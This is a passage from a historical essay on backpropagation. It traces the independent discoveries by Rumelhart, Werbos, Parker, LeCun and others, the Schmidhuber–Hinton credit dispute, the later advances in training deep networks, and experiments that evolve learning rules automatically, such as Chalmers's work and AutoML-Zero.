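Rumelhart, a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, became interested in neural networks at a conference in 1979. He then spent about six months going through the literature with Jay McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton. He had read *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on the limits of single-layer networks. He also knew the delta rule, and he knew that Rosenblatt had tried to send error signals backward without a principled way of doing it. Rumelhart gave this account in March 1993 in *Interview with David E. Rumelhart* (Anderson and Rosenfeld, 1993), and Liu quotes much of it.

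His idea was to pretend that the units were linear, calculate the derivatives on that basis, and put the smooth curves in afterward. In a linear network, the output's error times the weight v gives the hidden unit's share of the error. The delta rule can then treat this share as the hidden unit's own error:

Δw = c × (d − y) × v × x

In the worked example, the error is 0.6, v is 0.8 and x is 2, so the formula changes w by 0.96 times the learning rate. The correct change is 0.24 times the learning rate, because the slope of the hidden unit's curve is 0.25. Treating each unit as linear only near its current state, with the slope it has there, makes the formula exact. Rumelhart had this corrected method, which is backpropagation, in 1982.

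Werbos and Rumelhart both had a linear version before the full rule, although Werbos started with psychoanalysis and Rumelhart with the delta rule. The linear version was a step in their reasoning but was not useful as a network, because several layers of units that only sum their weighted inputs can compute no more than a single layer.

Rumelhart did not do much with backpropagation at first. For a 1983 meeting in Pittsburgh, he prepared slides for a talk on backpropagation and another on a different learning method, and gave the second. Hinton had argued against backpropagation when he first heard of it, and returned to it only after struggling with a method of his own for more than a year.

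Hinton first tested backpropagation on a network with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs, which had to turn on the output matching whichever input was on. Three on-off units have exactly eight combinations, so he expected the hidden units to learn a binary code. The weights did not have the right structure for one, and he decided that backpropagation wasn't much good after all. Then he saw that the error was zero. Hidden units with smooth activation curves can be partly on, which makes other codes possible, and the network had found one he had not thought of.

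Rumelhart and Hinton wrote up the work in 1985 with Ronald Williams, a mathematician in the San Diego group, and *Nature* published their short paper in 1986. They had the complete rule and had found that hidden units learned useful features on several tasks without anyone specifying them. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) attributes the paper's success more to its use of backpropagation in psychology than to backpropagation itself. Hinton credits the rule to Rumelhart, so Hinton and Williams are best described as having discovered what it could do.

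### Parker and LeCun

Parker described backpropagation in a 1982 invention report to Stanford University's licensing office, the same year Rumelhart discovered it. Parker called it "learning logic" and published it as a technical report at MIT in 1985. He later developed what Werbos describes as a new alternative to steepest descent, meaning a different way of using the derivatives that the backward pass computes.

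LeCun published his version in French in 1985, while he was a student in Paris. He worked with threshold units, which have no useful slope, so he passed back desired outputs instead of derivatives. Each hidden unit received a target, calculated from the targets of the units it fed and the weights of its connections to them, and adjusted its own weights to get closer to that target. This procedure differs from backpropagation but turns into it if the units have smooth activation functions and each target is only slightly different from the unit's output, because the small differences then behave like derivatives.

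In 1988 LeCun derived backpropagation itself from control theory. He treated training as the problem of minimizing the error E subject to the constraint that each layer's output xₖ must equal fₖ(xₖ₋₁, wₖ), where wₖ stands for the layer's weights. The standard technique is to give each constraint a multiplier λₖ and combine everything in a single expression:

L = E(x_N) + Σ λₖ(fₖ(xₖ₋₁, wₖ) − xₖ)

1. Setting the derivative of L with respect to each λₖ to zero gives xₖ = fₖ(xₖ₋₁, wₖ), which is the forward pass.
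2. Setting the derivative with respect to each xₖ to zero gives the backward recursion of the adjoint method, which is the backward pass.
3. The derivative with respect to wₖ is then the gradient for that layer's weights.

The multipliers are Kelley and Bryson's adjoint variables. LeCun presented this as a link to earlier work in control theory, so it is not another discovery of backpropagation. He made the link three years after his first paper, so it does not show that he had started from control theory.

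### Who could have learned from whom

Some later accounts say that Werbos built on Linnainmaa. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018), for example, says that he studied Linnainmaa's method in depth and then proposed it for neural networks. The dates make this very unlikely. Linnainmaa's 1970 thesis was in Finnish, and his English paper appeared two years after Werbos finished his thesis and at least four years after Werbos proposed the method. Werbos did not mention Linnainmaa when he described the method's origins in 1988, though he mentioned control theory and even a control textbook that he had never seen but a reviewer had pointed out. The mistake probably comes from misreading historians who say, as shorthand, that Werbos applied Linnainmaa's method to networks. They may mean only that the method was the same and that Linnainmaa published it first.

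Rumelhart and Werbos disagree about whether backpropagation was independently rediscovered. Rumelhart said in the interview that he had "no idea" Werbos had worked on the problem. He counted "at least three and maybe more" independent discoveries, and conceded that his group might have done better scholarship. In Mind Matters News' *Paul Werbos* (2021), Werbos said it was false that anyone had independently rediscovered backpropagation, but that he did not want to go into who did what and why.

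Werbos has described one way the idea might have reached Rumelhart's group. He says that in 1980 his boss at the US Department of Energy obtained money for research that sounded like neural networks, told him that he had the right idea but was not the right person, and funded the group. His boss could have passed something on, but Werbos offers no evidence that this happened.

News of the method did spread. At a party at MIT in the 1970s, Werbos heard a rumor about a technique called "continuous feedback" that found all the derivatives in a single pass. He wrote in 1988 that his main ideas had been "widely transmitted, both in writing and otherwise." Such a rumor would have been a strong hint to anyone looking for a learning rule. Werbos's thesis was easier to miss. Its title, *Beyond Regression*, didn't mention neural networks, and when he lent a copy to the pattern recognition researcher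 Laveen Kanal in 1975, it was soon buried under other papers on Kanal's desk.

Rumelhart's version is the more believable of the two. He described specific steps that led him to the rule, including a detour through linear units that he would hardly have needed if someone had told him to calculate derivatives backward. He then neglected the result for about two years, which would be odd if a funder had recommended it to him as the right idea. His group also acknowledged other people's work once they knew of it. Their 1986 book *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which gives a longer account of the method, credits both Parker and LeCun, as Werbos himself points out.

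Parker and Rumelhart look independent of each other. Baydin and colleagues, citing Hecht-Nielsen, report that Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making their own discovery, and that Parker later found Werbos's. Parker's independence from earlier work is harder to judge. Widrow and Bryson were both at Stanford in 1982. The MIT center that published Parker's 1985 report specialized in computing for economics and management, and Werbos had put backpropagation into MIT software for economic models ten years earlier. Nobody has shown that Parker learned of earlier work at either place, and he had filed his Stanford report before the MIT one appeared. But the absence of a citation is weaker evidence of independence for him than it would be for someone who worked elsewhere.

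LeCun's discovery is the easiest to identify as independent. He published before Rumelhart's group did, in another language, and his procedure differed from theirs in a way that a copy would not have. He has recalled describing his method in early 1985, at a workshop in the French Alps, to Terrence Sejnowski, a collaborator of Hinton's. Sejnowski had known about Rumelhart's rule since 1983 but did not mention it.

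Amari's 1967 paper appeared in English in a well-known engineering journal, so anyone could have read it. Rumelhart learned of it afterward, and nothing in Werbos's accounts suggests that he used it.

Soviet researchers may also have discovered backpropagation. The LessWrong post *Why the backpropagation algorithm became the "ignition button" of the modern AI* describes 1972 and 1973 papers by Alexander Galushkin and two colleagues, and a book by Galushkin that went to the printer in February 1974. According to the post, the book derives the gradient for a multilayer network step by step from the output backward, and tests it on small classifiers. This would be a full discovery, with a demonstration, a few months before Werbos's thesis. However, the post argues for renaming the algorithm after Galushkin, and parts of it are poorly reasoned. It claims that the six months between the book and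 the thesis rule out independent discovery, but a short gap makes copying less likely, especially across the Iron Curtain, and Werbos had made his proposal in 1972. Galushkin's work needs a careful, impartial reading.

These researchers most clearly shared the problem of how to train hidden units. Rumelhart had read Minsky and Papert's book, and Werbos had studied with Minsky and offered to write a paper with him solving the problem the book described, but Minsky declined. By the 1970s, anyone who knew the field knew that it needed a solution. This is a large part of what Merton meant by investigators turning their attention to the same thing.

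### The dispute over credit

The public argument about who invented backpropagation is mostly between Schmidhuber and Hinton. Schmidhuber has made his case repeatedly since at least 2014, when he wrote in *Who invented backpropagation?* that he had gone back to the original papers and talked to the pioneers. In his 2022 history, he dates a precursor in control theory to 1960, Linnainmaa's publication of backpropagation itself to 1970, and Werbos's application of it to neural networks to 1982. A 2025 revision keeps these dates. He rejects the idea that backpropagation is just Leibniz's chain rule. He acknowledges a conflict of interest because his history gives a prominent place to his own team's work.

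After Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, Schmidhuber objected that the prize announcement credited him with other people's inventions, including backpropagation, and that his best-known papers had left out important earlier work. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* quotes Hinton's 2020 reply on Reddit. Hinton wrote that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that Rumelhart had invented it "independently long after people in other fields." He said the group had failed to cite earlier inventors because they did not know the history when they first published. He claimed credit only for clearly demonstrating that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and he believed this demonstration had made it popular.

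Schmidhuber and Hinton agree on most of the facts. In his 2014 survey, Schmidhuber also says that the 1986 paper helped popularize backpropagation and demonstrated useful representations in hidden layers. They disagree about what scientists owe to predecessors they learn about later, and about how much credit belongs to the person who shows that a known method is worth using. Schmidhuber thinks that a popularizer should get credit for popularizing, and that someone who reinvents a method must say so after learning of the original. This standard is reasonable, and Hinton met it in his reply, though somewhat late.

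The argument resumed in October 2024, when Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics (Wadhwa, 2024, *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point*). One critic, quoted by Marcus in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, argued that the 1974 thesis gives Werbos "modern priority." Schmidhuber went further and called the award a prize for plagiarism, in a statement that Ciavarella reposted on an engineering forum.

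Plagiarism normally means copying, but Schmidhuber's complaint is about citations. He allows that the original offense may have been unintentional, and says it became deliberate when later surveys still did not credit the inventors. If Rumelhart had copied, there would be one fewer discovery to count. A group that did not cite earlier inventors because it had never heard of them treated them unfairly, but it still made a separate discovery. Deciding who deserves the prizes would therefore not change the number of separate discoveries. Of the people in the dispute, only Werbos has denied that the discoveries were separate.

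### Counting the discoveries

The table compares the work of everyone inside and outside the field with the five things the 1986 paper combined. The last column shows whether each person's work belongs in a low count of independent discoveries, a high count, or neither.

| Finder and dates | Chain rule | Backward recursion | Adjusts parameters | Multilayer network | Hidden units shown to learn | Count |
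|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley, 1960 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Low and high |
| Bryson and colleagues, 1961–62 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | High |
| Dreyfus, 1962 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Neither |
| Amari, 1967 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | In a small test | High |
| Linnainmaa, 1970 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Low and high |
| Ostrovskii and colleagues, 1971 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No | High |
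| Hachtel and colleagues, 1971 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Neither |
| Werbos, 1971–82 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | High |
| Galushkin, 1972–74 | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | Reported | High |
| Speelpenning, 1980 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | High |
| Baur and Strassen, 1982–83 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | High |
| Rumelhart, with Hinton and Williams, 1982–86 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low and high |
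| Parker, 1982–85 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | High |
| LeCun, 1985 | Implicit | In a variant | Yes | Yes | Unclear | High |
| Griewank, 1987–89 | Yes | Yes | Intended | No | No | High |

The high count is 13. It includes every case where it is doubtful that the method was the same or that the finder was independent. It excludes only Dreyfus, who claimed just a simpler derivation, and Hachtel's group, who started from the adjoint equation.

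The low count is 3 discoveries, one in control theory (Kelley and Bryson, counted together), one by Linnainmaa and one by Rumelhart. It includes only discoveries with a definite backward recursion and excludes anyone who could plausibly have learned the idea from someone earlier. Werbos is excluded because he had studied control, Parker because of where he worked, and Ostrovskii because control theory was well developed in the Soviet Union by 1965. Speelpenning, Baur and Strassen, and Griewank all came after Linnainmaa's English paper. LeCun's procedure was a variant, it is unclear whether Amari had the recursion, and the evidence for Galushkin comes from a partisan account.

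The low count is probably too strict. Werbos had studied control theory, but that doesn't mean he took his method from it, and his first, linear version looks more like Freud's ideas than Bryson's. LeCun could have turned his variant into the standard form by changing the units. Including Werbos and LeCun brings the count to five. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about people who worked near an earlier discoverer and may have heard something useful.

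Between one and six people discovered the rule and applied it to multilayer networks, depending on the criteria. Only Rumelhart meets every criterion, and the other five are Amari, Werbos, Galushkin, Parker and LeCun. Even the three discoveries in the low count had quite different purposes.

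## How long the search took and what was missing afterwards

How long the search took depends on which events count as its start and end. There are several reasonable choices for each, so the dates of the discoveries are not enough to determine its length.

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts modeled the neuron as a unit that is either on or off, and worked out what fixed networks of such units could compute. In 1958 Rosenblatt published the perceptron, a network of on-off units that learned from its mistakes, but only in its last layer of connections. The delta rule followed in 1960. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins clearly stated the hidden-unit problem. Hawkins noted that a single layer cannot, for example, recognize when exactly one of two inputs is on, and that extra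 layers would remove the limit, but nobody had found a general way to teach them.

### Between ten and 43 years

The table gives the number of years from each starting point to three possible end points.

| Starting point | Werbos proposes backpropagation for networks (1971) | Werbos publishes that use (1982) | Rumelhart's group shows hidden units learning (1986) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model neuron, 1943 | 28 | 39 | 43 |
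| Perceptron, 1958 | 13 | 24 | 28 |
| Delta rule, 1960 | 11 | 22 | 26 |
| Hawkins's review, 1961 | 10 | 21 | 25 |

The 43-year figure measures the growth of a whole field more than the length of a search. McCulloch and Pitts were not looking for a learning rule and had no computer to run one on. Hawkins's review is a better starting point for timing the search, because by then the question had been published and several groups were working on it.

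The best end point for the search depends on what one wants to know. Somebody had the idea by 1971, but other people had little reason to believe in it until 1986. For most of those 15 years, the idea was neglected or its supporters were trying to persuade others. Even the ten years from Hawkins's review to 1971 may be too long an estimate for finding the idea itself. Amari published gradient descent for multilayer networks six years after the review, and Kelley had published the backward calculation for flight paths a year before it.

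The people who found a rule took less time than the field as a whole. Rumelhart found the rule three years after he became interested in neural networks. Werbos proposed his rule about seven years after he rejected Hebb's, though he did a good deal else in between. Widrow's group tried for about five years and gave up.

### How many people were looking

In their 1969 book, Minsky and Papert wrote that "perhaps as many as a hundred groups, large and small" had experimented with perceptrons. They were critics of the approach, and a large number of groups made the disappointing results look worse. Most of these groups probably tested the basic machine and did not try to train hidden units. Olazaran describes three that did: Rosenblatt's at Cornell, Widrow's at Stanford, and one led by Charles Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute.

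If a hundred groups averaged three people and lasted five years, they put in 1,500 person-years. If a tenth of that went into hidden units, the search in the 1960s took about 150 person-years. Each of these guesses could be off by a factor of two or three.

Far fewer people were searching in the 1970s. Rosen's group turned to robotics around 1965 or 1966, as its money ran out, and Widrow's moved to adaptive antennas and filters at about the same time. Both left before Minsky and Papert's book appeared, so the book cannot be the main reason they stopped. Olazaran cites a count by Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere that puts the field at about 200 researchers by 1986 and 1,200 by 1988. The search from 1961 to 1986 therefore probably took a few hundred person-years, most of them before 1967.

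### Rosenblatt's backward corrections

Rosenblatt made the most determined early attempt to train hidden units in *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962). His perceptrons normally had fixed, random connections from the sensors to the hidden units. In one chapter he let these connections learn too, and ran into the credit assignment problem.

His "back-propagating" procedure relied on guesses about what each hidden unit should have done. When an output was wrong, the procedure applied the following rules to each hidden unit connected to that output. The probabilities are from some of his experiments.

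| Hidden unit | Effect of its connection on the wrong output | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| On | Pushes it the wrong way | Try to turn the unit off, with probability 0.9 |
| On | Pushes it the right way | None |
| Off | Would push it the right way | Try to turn the unit on, with probability 0.3 |
| Off | Would push it the wrong way, or has no effect | Try to turn the unit on, with probability 0.1 |

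To turn a unit on or off, the procedure strengthened or weakened all its active incoming connections by a fixed amount. Without the last rule in the table, which looks counterintuitive, a network whose hidden units were all off could have stayed that way.

Rosenblatt's procedure had much in common with backpropagation. In both, the signs of the output's error and of the hidden unit's connection to the output determine which way to push the hidden unit. Backpropagation also uses their sizes, whereas Rosenblatt used only the signs and chose at random whether to change the unit. A hidden unit with a connection of 0.01 to the output was as likely to change as one with a connection of 10, although changing the first would hardly have helped.

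He proved that the procedure would eventually find a solution if one existed, provided the connections to the outputs stayed within limits, but the proof puts no useful limit on how long this would take. His colleague Carl Kesler tested the procedure on small simulated perceptrons that had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Letting the connections into the hidden units learn improved performance when there were 20 hidden units with 50 connections into each, but made little difference when each had only four. When the hidden units changed too readily, the network learned more slowly than if they had been fixed, because they kept changing while the output layer was still adjusting to them.

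The same book has a chapter on units with continuous outputs, three chapters before the one on backward corrections. Rosenblatt therefore had both continuous units and the idea of sending errors backward, but he stated his theorems about backward corrections for on-off units.

He also had less reason than later researchers to look for something better. He had shown that a perceptron with enough fixed, random hidden units could learn any classification, so training the hidden units would save time and equipment but not make anything new possible. In his list of open problems, he included finding an efficient way to train the earlier connections among the "mopping-up" operations. He was baffled instead by how a perceptron could separate a figure from its background or recognize that one object was inside another.

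### Why threshold units were an obstacle

Widrow's group used a different rule of thumb. Widrow's principle in 1962 was to give responsibility to whichever unit "can most easily assume it." Suppose three units vote on the answer, the correct answer is +1, and their weighted sums are −0.1, −0.8 and +0.5. Two of the three vote −1, so the answer is wrong. The rule adjusts the first unit, because its sum needs the smallest change to switch its vote.

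This worked when the second layer was a fixed majority vote, because the group then knew what each change in the first layer would do. Widrow also reported some success in training both layers of a very small network, in which three units fed a fourth, but he never found a general rule for training a second layer along with the first. He told Olazaran that the group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded." Rosen said that his own group had considered this the most critical problem and that everybody knew about it.

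The threshold was the obstacle because it hides the effect of small changes in the weights. Measuring the error before the threshold had solved this for a single layer, but a two-layer network without thresholds can do no more than a single layer. The solution was to replace each threshold with a smooth rising curve.

Early researchers used thresholds because McCulloch and Pitts had described neurons that way and because engineers wanted machines that gave yes-or-no answers. Widrow and Lehr (1990) point out in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* that a threshold is also easier for digital equipment to compute than a smooth curve. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski later said that threshold units and smooth units look very similar, but that "mathematically it's like night to day."

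In 1987 Widrow and two colleagues at Stanford devised a method for training several layers of threshold units, the problem that had defeated him in the 1960s. Winter and Widrow, in *Madaline Rule II*, report that it successfully trained part of a system for recognizing patterns regardless of their position, so the problem was difficult but not impossible. In 1988 David Andes, at a US Navy laboratory, replaced the thresholds in this method with smooth curves. Widrow and Lehr write that Widrow and his students were the first to recognize the result as mathematically equivalent to backpropagation. Replacing the thresholds was therefore the only change Widrow's method needed, but this was not another independent discovery, because researchers already knew by then that smooth units worked.

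### Minsky, Hinton and Rumelhart

Some people who heard about backpropagation early rejected it. Werbos says he took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and explained that units with graded outputs would make it possible to calculate derivatives. He says Minsky replied that everyone knew neurons fire all or nothing, as in McCulloch and Pitts's model. Werbos objected that recordings from real neurons show bursts of firing whose strength varies continuously, but he did not persuade Minsky.

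Minsky remembered the idea too, but gave other reasons for turning it down. When Olazaran asked him about research funding in the 1960s, he mentioned someone who had thought of backpropagation, and agreed when Olazaran suggested Werbos's name. Minsky called the idea "certainly trivial" and said he had not considered it practical, because it needed perhaps 100,000 repetitions, computers around 1970 may have been too slow, and such methods usually got stuck. Minsky's recollection is valuable because most of the evidence for Werbos's early work comes from Werbos, and Minsky had no interest in helping Werbos's case.

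When Rumelhart told Hinton about the method in 1982, Hinton first objected that it could not break symmetry. If two hidden units start with identical incoming and outgoing weights, they produce the same output and receive the same share of the error, so every correction changes them equally. They stay identical, and the network can compute no more than it could with one of them. Hinton recalled taking the argument from Rosenblatt's book.

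Rosenblatt had proved that a procedure with no randomness could fail in this way, and concluded that the corrections had to be partly random. But his example assumed that all the weights started equal. Starting from small random weights also solves the problem, and is much simpler, because the corrections can then follow the gradient exactly. This answer to Hinton's objection was easy, but Hinton, one of the best-informed people in the field, did not see it at once.

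Hinton also objected that gradient descent would stall in a local minimum, where no small change helps, and nobody could prove that it wouldn't. He preferred the Boltzmann machine, a network of on-off units that behave partly at random, which he had developed with Sejnowski. It could train hidden units, and Olazaran calls it the first solution to the multilayer problem, but it was very slow. When Hinton finally asked his students to program backpropagation, they refused, telling him that real neurons do not send each other exact numbers, so he wrote the program himself over a weekend.

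Rumelhart also found his own method, backpropagation, discouragingly slow. He had wanted to use it in a model of how children learn the past tense of verbs, but set it aside when he discovered a way of coding the words that made hidden units unnecessary.

### A hard idea, or an easy one with something in the way

The idea may have been hard to find. At least three groups, one of which included the inventors of the delta rule, worked on exactly this problem, knew that it mattered, and failed to solve it. Minsky and Papert, who had studied perceptrons for years, wrote in 1969 that extending them to many layers was probably "sterile," although they called the question important for research.

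On the other reading, the idea was easy once people stopped assuming that units must be on or off. Papert came close to this view in the 1980s. He told Olazaran that everybody had known about gradient descent, that it was "in the culture," and that anyone could have run the experiments in the 1960s. Olazaran replies that the idea cannot have been obvious, because the people who most wanted a solution had not seen it. He also suspects that Papert, who was still criticizing neural networks, wanted to make backpropagation look trivial.

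Papert was right about the experiments, at least the small ones. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (1986), Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams trained a network to tell whether an odd or even number of its four inputs were on. It had four hidden units and about 25 adjustable numbers, and learned the task after 45,200 presentations. Each presentation takes about 75 multiplications, plus computing five values of a smooth curve, so the training took several million operations. The IBM 704, which Kesler used for some of Rosenblatt's simulations, could multiply a few thousand times a second and could have finished the training in about an hour.

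Computing time was expensive, though, and finding good settings took several tries. Larger demonstrations would have been much harder. NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1986 to pronounce English text, needed about 12 hours of training on a computer of the time. It reached 95% accuracy on the words it had trained on and 78% on new ones. The same job could have taken a 1960 machine weeks. Scarce computing is therefore a good explanation for why someone who had found the rule in the 1960s might not have seen its value, but it doesn't explain well why nobody found it.

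The assumption that units must be on-off explains more. People who gave it up, or never held it, tended to reach the gradient within a few years, as Amari, Werbos and Rumelhart did. The hard step was choosing what to differentiate, after which the derivation was easy. Discarding a wrong assumption is part of solving a problem, and often the hardest part, so measuring the search only from when each person saw that units could be smooth would make learning rules seem easier to find than they were.

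The long delay is also weaker evidence of difficulty than it appears, because shared assumptions make repeated failures count for less, just as shared advantages do for repeated successes. Rosenblatt, Widrow and Rosen's group all took their units from the same tradition and got stuck on the same problem, which is closer to one failure than to three. The control engineers never met this problem because they worked with smooth quantities like speed and height.

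### What people added after 1986

The years after 1986 are a good test of the view that the learning rule was never the hard part, because critics and supporters had predicted different outcomes.

In 1988 Minsky and Papert argued that methods like backpropagation work on easy problems but usually become impractical as problems grow. They pointed to the 45,200 presentations for a task with four inputs, and asked whether this was a good result or a bad one. That year the US military research agency DARPA began a program on neural networks, which its deputy director of research, Craig Fields, admitted was a gamble. The hope was that large networks would do well on large problems even though small ones had done only modestly on small problems. Fields said the theory was "not good enough to support that statement," according to a report that Olazaran quotes. A study for the agency had led to a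 proposal for $390 million over eight years, but DARPA approved $33 million for 28 months.

Networks with many layers were hard to train at first because the backward pass multiplies the derivative by the slope of the unit's curve at each hidden layer. For the curve in the worked example, that slope is never more than 0.25, so ten such layers shrink a derivative to at most about a millionth of its size, unless large weights compensate. The earliest layers then hardly learn. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem.

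Two simple changes made the shrinking of derivatives much less serious. One was to use rectified units, which output zero when their total is negative and the total itself when it is positive. An active unit then has a slope of exactly 1, so multiplying by the slope repeatedly does not shrink the derivative. The other was to choose a better size for the random starting weights. If a unit adds up 100 inputs, and both the inputs and the random weights have a typical size of 1, the positive and negative terms partly cancel and the total has a typical size of 10. The next layer's totals are ten times larger again unless the unit's curve flattens them, and where the curve is flat, its slope is nearly zero. Starting weights of about 0.1 keep the totals near 1. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio worked out starting sizes that keep both the forward signals and the backward derivatives roughly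 constant across layers.

Computing power mattered more. In the late 2000s researchers began to train networks on graphics processors, chips designed for video games that carry out many simple calculations at once. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and three colleagues, including Schmidhuber, used them to train ordinary multilayer networks to read handwritten digits. They kept the plain backpropagation of the 1980s, without rectified units, but added more layers, larger layers and many distorted copies of the training images. The error rate fell to 0.35%, the best result on that test at the time. This is some of the most direct historical evidence for the third view.

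Two years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a network, AlexNet, to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labeled images, which other researchers had collected from the internet. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors. AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the correct label 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up in that year's competition. It used rectified units, and its architecture descended from a network that LeCun had built in the late 1980s to read postal codes. AlexNet's weights changed by gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each change over into the next. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had described this procedure in *Nature* in 1986.

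Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, tens of billions of times as many as the symmetry experiment in the *Nature* paper, which took about 10⁷.

Backpropagation still mattered. Without it, finding each set of derivatives for AlexNet by nudging one weight at a time would have taken 60 million runs, and training on the same two processors would have lasted about 300,000 years. People had to wait longer for powerful enough computers than for the formula, but without the formula those computers would have been useless for training such a network.

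### Computing power and better algorithms since 2012

Researchers have kept changing the networks and how they train them. In 2015 they added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, which made it practical to train networks with more than a hundred layers. The transformer, a 2017 architecture that most language models use, lets a network weigh the relevance of every earlier word when predicting the next. Many researchers also replaced ordinary gradient descent with Adam, a 2014 method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. All of these still use backpropagation to compute derivatives.

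In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effect of such improvements from that of computing power, using language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a saving of roughly 90,000-fold over eleven years. Their range for the halving time was five to 14 months, so the saving could be anywhere from about 700-fold to tens of millions-fold. They still concluded that growth in computing power had contributed more, accounting for perhaps 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance.

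This division is somewhat artificial, because some improvements help only large networks, and researchers with more computing power can test more ideas. But nearly all the algorithmic improvements in the estimate are changes to architecture, data or how derivatives are used. The method of calculating derivatives has stayed the same, so the estimate supports the third view whatever the true shares are.

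It is harder to say whether people had to keep changing the rule before it was useful. A strict critic could count rectified units, careful starting weights and Adam as parts of a good learning rule that the discoverers did not have. Someone who found backpropagation in 1971 and had a computer from 2012 would probably still have needed several years to learn which networks it trains well. This was difficult in a different way from the search that ended in 1982. Thousands of people worked it out by trial and error once computers could run each trial quickly.

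By late 2026, systems trained with backpropagation could hold conversations, write software, control robots and prove theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. Minsky and Papert were wrong to predict that the method would fail on large problems, but they were closer to right in complaining about the number of repetitions it needed. Meta trained its Llama 3 language models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion word fragments, whereas a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. A rat that falls ill once after tasting a new flavor may avoid that flavor from then on.

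The comparison is not entirely fair, because a trained language model can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights, and a rat is born with a nervous system that evolution has prepared for learning about food. Nobody has settled whether animals learn from so little because their brains use a better rule than backpropagation or because they start with more built in.

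## Whether automated search finds the same rules

A computer program that generates learning rules, tests them and keeps the better ones starts without the human discoverers' shared education or a brain that can already learn. If it finds the same rules, the strength of that evidence depends on what its designers built into the search.

The experiments imitate the evolution of learning. An outer search varies the learning rule and keeps or discards each variant according to how well networks learn with it.

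### Evolving a rule in 35 bits

In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) used simulated evolution to look for learning rules. His networks had a single layer, with two to seven inputs and one output. After each example, the rule changed every weight using only four numbers: the input x, the output y, the correct output d and the current weight w. The change was a weighted sum of these numbers and their six pairwise products, such as xy and xd, so each rule had ten coefficients. Each coefficient could be 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4 and took three bits, and five more bits set the overall scale.

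Chalmers used 30 classification tasks that a single layer can learn, and drew 20 of them for each run. A rule's fitness was roughly the accuracy that networks reached after ten passes through the examples, where 50% was chance. Each run began with 40 random rules, each encoded as a string of 35 bits, and lasted 1,000 generations. Fitter strings left more copies, most copies swapped a stretch of bits with a partner, and each bit had a 1% chance of flipping.

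At the start, no rule scored above 60%. After 1,000 generations, the best rules from ten runs averaged 92.3%.

| Best rule at the end of a run | Fitness |
|---|---|
| 8(x − 0.5)(d − y) | 98.3% |
| 4x(d − y), the delta rule | 98.0% |
| 4(x − 0.25)(d − y) | 97.6% |
| x(d − y), the delta rule with a lower learning rate | 89.6% |
| Six other rules | 79.2% to 94.3% |

Chalmers estimated that the delta rule appeared in perhaps 20% of all runs with similar settings. The top rule in the table is closely related to the delta rule. It changes the weight of an input of 0 by the same amount as the weight of an input of 1, but in the opposite direction, as Adaline did.

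The delta rule was common enough among the possible strings that a random search could occasionally find it. A string encodes the rule if eight coefficients are zero and the other two are equal and opposite, with the right overall sign. Counting every learning rate, 23,040 of the 34 billion strings meet these conditions, or about one in 1.5 million. A run tested at most 40,000 strings, and that many picked at random would include the delta rule about 3% of the time. Selection raised this to about 20%.

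Chalmers had included the delta rule among the possible rules. He wrote that its presence was "not, of course, entirely coincidental," and that someone might accuse him of using prior knowledge. He argued that such a simple rule could be included without much rigging, but thought backpropagation would need either a highly complex coding or one designed in advance to allow it. A rule using only his four numbers could not express backpropagation, because they did not include any weights from later layers.

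Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier began similar work at about the same time. They treated the rule for changing a synapse, the connection between two neurons, as a formula with adjustable parameters, which they set with standard optimization methods, including gradient descent. In 1994, using a network of four neurons, they also evolved the form of the formula, which could combine its inputs by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. According to *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020), this search assumed a network with a backward pass that already supplied the gradient, so it could find better ways to use the derivatives from backpropagation but could not discover backpropagation itself.

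### What AutoML-Zero built in

Real and colleagues, at Google, tried to build in much less. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions, and one that could change the memory after the correct answer arrived. The search filled these parts with instructions from a set of 65 operations, chosen to resemble what a student learns before calculus, such as adding numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The set included no derivatives or ready-made network layers.

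The paper is best known for reporting that evolution discovered two-layer networks trained by backpropagation. Its introduction says that the search started from empty programs, but the detailed settings for that experiment show much tighter restrictions:

- The programs started with random instructions, and their three parts had fixed lengths of 21, 3 and 9 instructions.
- The menu contained only operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The learning part could use eight.
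- The data came from "teacher" networks with random weights and one hidden layer, so a two-layer network could fit them exactly.

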